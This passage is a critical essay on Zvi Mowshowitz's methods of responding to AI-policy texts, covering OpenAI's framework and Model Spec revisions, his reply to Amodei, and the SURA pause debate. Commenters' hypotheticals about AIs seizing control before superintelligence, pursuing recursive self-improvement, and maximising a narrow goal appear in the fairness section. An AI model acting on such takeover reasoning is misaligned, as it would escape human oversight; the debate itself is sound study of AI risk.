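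The change from "all" to "many" mattered too. OpenAI said it gave the rating because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. That would not have met the first test in the 2023 wording, though Astra might have met the second. There is no evidence that OpenAI lowered the threshold because of Mowshowitz. He had a better claim to have foreseen the timing, since he wrote in May 2025 that he was not at all confident Critical abilities were far away, and OpenAI announced one 16 months later.

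Version 1 of the framework also assigned testing duties to the Preparedness team by name, but version 2 never mentions the team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the report is right, disbanding the team broke no clause of version 2.

### Comparing the Model Spec

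Mowshowitz compared versions more systematically in autumn 2026. On 29 October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz had covered an earlier version in depth, and in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) he worked from a diff, a document that marks every difference between two texts.

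OpenAI removed the separate sections "love humanity" and "be curious" and described this as deleting style guidance. Mowshowitz replied that loving humanity is not a style. OpenAI also demoted the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, so users can now explicitly override it. According to Anthropic's Claude Opus, the demotion made no practical difference, but it still made Mowshowitz sad.

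Before going into detail, he said that overall the new Spec is much like the old one, which he considered solid. He called the post highly "optional", and in his roundup *AI #193* (2026) he called it "one for diehards only". Most readers can therefore stop after the introduction, while the few who train or test models can go on to the individual edits.

### A procedure to copy

1. **Compare the versions.** A diff works well when most of the old wording survives, as in the Model Spec. When the company has reorganized the document, take the old version one clause at a time and look for its replacement in the new one. Reading only the new version will not reveal a missing clause.
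2. **Mark each promise.** Copy the exact words and separate "will" from "expect", "may" and "if we deem". Write down what triggers the promise, who decides that the trigger has occurred, and what ends the obligation.
3. **Note what vanished.** Check the list against the company's change log, and include promises from the announcement as well as the document. For an altered threshold, work out whether a model could now reach it sooner or later than before.
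4. **State the verdict.** Put it first, with the two or three clauses it depends on, and quote those clauses in full so that readers can check the judgement without opening the framework.

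## Length, selection and fairness

In 2024 Mowshowitz wrote a post going through the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Cowen linked to it on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Zvi Mowshowitz covers my podcast with Dwarkesh Patel*, and called it "very long, very detailed, and very good". He excerpted a passage in which Mowshowitz says he will pause to set the record straight because Cowen misinterprets a few statements in ways that are "extremely frustrating" and out of character.

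Cowen did not say whether he accepted the correction, but he does protest when he thinks a critic has misread him. A year earlier, in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), he called Scott Alexander's reply to one of his arguments about AI a "gross misrepresentation", although he is a big fan of Alexander's. Many of his complaints concerned omissions, such as his point that AI development is happening anyway and his argument about China. A critic who works through a text in order is less likely to miss such major points. Cowen also complained about the negative bias of "long-worded, rationalist treatments" of AI, though he evidently makes exceptions, since Mowshowitz's posts fit that description rather well.

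### The cost in reading time

One LessWrong reader told Mowshowitz that none of his posts had been enjoyable to read, though they always contained something valuable. The reader had to work out which words were jargon, which were filler and which were meant literally, and guessed that Mowshowitz was not allowing for limited working memory. Mowshowitz thanked the reader and said he needed to fix the problem, but added that he was already trying hard to keep things short and that explaining his jargon would make the posts longer.

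Other readers in the same discussion found his posts easy to read. One said this was because they had talked with Mowshowitz so often that they heard the text in his voice, an advantage newcomers don't have.

Replying passage by passage reduces the load on readers' working memory, because they only have to hold one claim at a time, but it doesn't help them understand unexplained references. In his post on *The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz opens the discussion of protecting jobs with "Okay, candlemakers, lay out your petitions." He is alluding to Frédéric Bastiat's nineteenth-century satire in which candlemakers demand protection from the sun, but he doesn't explain the allusion.

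A second complaint came up when LessWrong readers were choosing posts for a printed collection. A reviewer praised Mowshowitz's "Simple Rules of Law" but objected to its length of 8,500 words, about 4% of the previous year's book. The reviewer thought the post deserved a lot of space, but probably a bit less than that. Mowshowitz answered that he had not written the post quickly, but had not tried to make it as short as possible, and that he would shorten it if it was selected. He seems to treat concision as extra work that needs a reason, such as a page limit, which a blog doesn't have. He replied "Well, kinda. I test that theory a lot" when Alexander advised that a writer who has earned readers' attention can keep going indefinitely.

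In the same roundup, he makes an argument that could also defend long posts. He would happily accept a stream of articles even if he wanted only half of them, because he can discard a bad one in a minute and spend an hour on a good one. He considers the same mix of tweets much worse, since judging a tweet takes nearly as long as reading it. The argument works for a long essay with one thesis, but a line-by-line post is closer to a stream of tweets, because readers have to look at every reply to find the good ones. His headings make this easier, though some are jokes and don't help.

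How much time a post saves or adds depends on what it replaces. *The Adolescence of Technology* runs to about 20,000 words, and Mowshowitz's reply to about 9,000, quotations included. At 250 words a minute, the essay takes 80 minutes and the reply 36. Reading only the reply therefore saves 44 minutes, but reading both takes nearly two hours. Many people will read neither. Mowshowitz links to a summary of the essay on X that had drawn three million views, calls it "slop", and complains that it presents Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. The reply is well worth 36 minutes for someone who would otherwise have seen only that summary.

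### What the selection leaves out

About 3,000 of the 9,000 words in the reply are Amodei's, so Mowshowitz quotes roughly 15% of the essay. Coverage is better measured by points than by words, since a point may need only a sentence. Amodei puts much of his argument in lists, so his points can be counted. The table shows how Mowshowitz handles six of them.

| Amodei's list | Items | Reported | Answered one by one |
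|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from a "country of geniuses" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defences against AI that acts on its own | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Defences against biological attack | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI tools that favour autocracy | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Defences against autocracy | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Remedies for lost jobs | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **26** | **26** | **17** |

Mowshowitz reports every item, which few short replies could do, but he reports some only by name. He keeps Amodei's explanation of surveillance, one of the four tools of autocracy, and reduces the other three to labels such as "AI propaganda". He answers the five remedies for lost jobs together, saying that they mostly buy a little time.

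The gap in the fifth row matters more. Amodei's second defence against autocracy is to use AI to strengthen democracies, which he gives as the reason Anthropic supplies AI to American and allied defence and intelligence agencies. Mowshowitz quotes the passage but does not reply to it, although this was the natural place to defend his doubts about an adversarial framing.

Mowshowitz's cuts within a passage are harder to notice. He accuses Amodei of attacking a strawman on the basis of a sentence about AIs "monomaniacally focused" on one narrow goal, and ends his quotation there. A LessWrong commenter quoted the next two sentences, in which Amodei credits Anthropic's researchers with finding that models are psychologically complex, and adds that models inherit many humanlike motivations from the human writing they first learn from. These sentences don't answer the strawman charge, because they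 describe how models behave, not what Amodei's critics believe. But they are his evidence on the question that divides the two men, which is whether we can learn much about future models from today's messy ones. Mowshowitz later responds to the phrase "psychologically complex", so he had read the passage, but his readers see the response without having seen the evidence.

The form does guard against critics choosing only the examples that suit their case. When somebody else has set the list, readers can see which items the critic found awkward. The reviewer of "Simple Rules of Law" liked that Mowshowitz was explaining a list of issues he "didn't get to cherry pick".

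Mowshowitz also defends leaving out his reasons. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked about a disagreement he had stated but not explained. He replied that it is good practice to note strong disagreements, but that if he explained them all he would "never finish the post" and the explanations would take over the discussion, as this one partly had. The commenter had also guessed at his reason, and Mowshowitz said the guess identified a real problem but not the main one. Leaving out the reasons saves the writer time, but readers will guess at them and may be wrong.

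### Fairness to the person quoted

Some of the LessWrong comments on the Amodei post dispute its arguments, and one calls the accusation of strawmanning false. Yudkowsky had explained that an AI with a hundred wants would be as dangerous as an AI that wants only paperclips. The commenter replied that it would also behave much like the paperclip AI, as if it had one narrow goal. Suppose an AI values a paperclip at 2 and a staple at 3, and both take the same resources to make. It gets the highest score by making only staples. Yudkowsky had specified that the value of each thing levels off at a different rate as the AI gets more of it. The commenter argued that such an AI would turn almost the whole universe into whichever thing's value levels off most slowly. In the commenter's view, Amodei's main mistake was to call single-mindedness a "hidden assumption", when his critics had carefully argued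 for it as a conclusion.

The commenter is half right. Amodei's phrase describes the behaviour that many of his critics predict, so Mowshowitz should have made a narrower charge. But Amodei dismissed the critics for supposedly assuming the behaviour without noticing, and the comment confirms that they did not.

Another commenter questioned Mowshowitz's statement that a country of AI geniuses would "very obviously" go into full recursive self-improvement. The commenter argued that such AIs would realize that building something much smarter is dangerous for them too, and might hold off until they could do it safely. A third person found this too hopeful, since companies will probably train these AIs to do research and the AIs may want to continue it. The objector replied that the scenario is not hopeful, because AIs that seize control before they are superintelligent would be less able to take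 care over the outcome, which makes human extinction more likely. The exchange doesn't settle the question, but it shows that "very obviously" was too strong. Mowshowitz gave the point one paragraph, and in a post that covers so much ground, readers can easily mistake a contested premise for a passing remark.

Mowshowitz also sums up the essay's central message in single quotation marks, as if Amodei were speaking: the danger is real, "but careful not to take it too seriously or speak that too plainly". Amodei wrote no such sentence. Later in the post, Mowshowitz quotes him saying that humanity "needs to wake up", which is hard to reconcile with a warning against taking the danger too seriously. Regular readers will recognize the mockery, but a newcomer may take it for a real quotation. The invented line also weakens a post whose main complaint is that Amodei misdescribes other people's views.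 A writer who borrows the method should keep quotation marks for words that the author wrote.

#### When the quotations disappear

Quotation marks and indents can get lost when a post moves between sites. One of Zvi's crossposts to the Effective Altruism Forum lost its block quotes, and he put them back by hand. He said he had edited the post in Substack, moved it to Google Docs so that people could comment, and then pasted it back. In another comment he said he still had no good solution, and gave anyone permission to make versions of his posts with the quotations included as text.

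If the indent is lost but the quoted words remain, the quotation and the reply read as one speaker. In the Amodei post, Amodei says that autonomous weapons and strategic decision-making are "harder lines to draw" than mass surveillance. The next paragraph begins, "It is difficult to draw clear lines on such questions". Mowshowitz wrote that, but without the indent Amodei seems to be continuing. If the quoted words are lost too, a reply such as "Yes. Well said." has nothing to refer to. Naming the speaker or the subject in the first sentence of each reply would prevent most of this confusion and add a few words each time.

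### Writing about other people's writing

Mowshowitz paraphrases Alexander's advice against blogging about other blogs as "Introduce new info or GTFO." He answers that a post must work with or without the source, which is a different test, because a post could pass it without containing any new facts. In the same roundup, he reports contrary advice from the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks new bloggers should start by reacting to what others are discussing. Mowshowitz also admits to a weakness on Alexander's test. The journalist Jasmine Sun may hold fifty conversations about a subject before she writes. Mowshowitz, who learns mainly from what is already in writing, doubts he has ever held even two and says he should go to the sources more often.

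In November 2026 he replied line by line to Alexander's own "Against SURA". SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is Alexander's name for the view that AI companies and countries should stop building dangerous AI whatever their rivals do, and that worried employees should quit. Alexander supports working for a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it will probably fail. He argues that SURA would ruin the fallback, Plan C, in which the more safety-minded companies stay in the race.

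Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) presents the argument before the details. He quotes Alexander's definition of SURA, then sets out seven core claims in what he calls an "ITT summary". ITT stands for "ideological Turing test", which means stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent's allies would take it for their own. He then gives a numbered list of short replies to the claims before the longer sections. Most of the eighteen parts in the contents list have titles that state Mowshowitz's own position, so the post is not strictly a line-by-line reply.

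The opening serves newcomers well. They can see that Mowshowitz accepts the second claim, that a pause is the best plan but much of the hope lies in Plan C, and considers it Alexander's strongest. He also thinks even a reasonable version of SURA would probably help Plan C, though he is unsure. He warns that he does not endorse the claims he leaves unmentioned. The Amodei post needed a similar warning, since he could have said nothing about defence agencies because he agreed or because he lacked time.

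The sparse quotation serves newcomers less well. Mowshowitz says he mostly avoids quoting Alexander because most of his readers have probably read the original. Anyone who hasn't must take the seven claims on trust, and one of the summaries is thin because it defines Plan C as everything other than working for a global pause, without saying what the plan's supporters would do.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The safety-minded companies widen their lead, pause among themselves when AI is about to become dangerous, concentrate on making one system safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up. Buterin announced an argument in six parts, but his central accusation is that Plan C conflicts with what Alexander taught in the 2010s. Alexander said people should prefer "asymmetric weapons", methods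 such as honest debate that work better for whoever is right. Plan C relies on getting powerful AI first, and anyone convinced of their own goodness could justify doing that in the same way.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving also kept his reply narrow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he objected that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In a better version, a company stops its frontier training, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if nobody else follows. Irving also disputed Alexander's view that it is easier to get companies to agree to a conditional pause than to an outright one. He argued that a conditional pause obliges companies to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which they seldom do.

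Mowshowitz makes nearly the same distinction in his fourth short reply, separating "extreme forms" of SURA from reasonable ones. He gives it one sentence, while Irving designs the reasonable form and shows how it would work. Mowshowitz is the better starting point for a reader who wants a full list of the faults in "Against SURA", but a company considering a pause would learn more from Irving.

Mowshowitz also included other people's responses in his post. Three days later, in his weekly roundup, he called the argument the big debate of the week and added a section of further replies.

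Alexander replied to Buterin on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of the reply. Alexander says he favours bargains that benefit everyone, and that a mutual pause is his first choice. If bargaining fails, though, he does not think the better side should surrender. He compares SURA to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

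This doesn't show that he ignored Mowshowitz and Irving, or that he chose to answer Buterin because of the form of Buterin's reply. Buterin had called him a personal hero and quoted his old essays back at him, which would tempt most writers to respond. But a single accusation is easier to answer than eighteen sections, and easier for others to take up. Ben Pace, for instance, offered rival analogies in a short post. In the last, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one, and an employee has to decide whether to stay.
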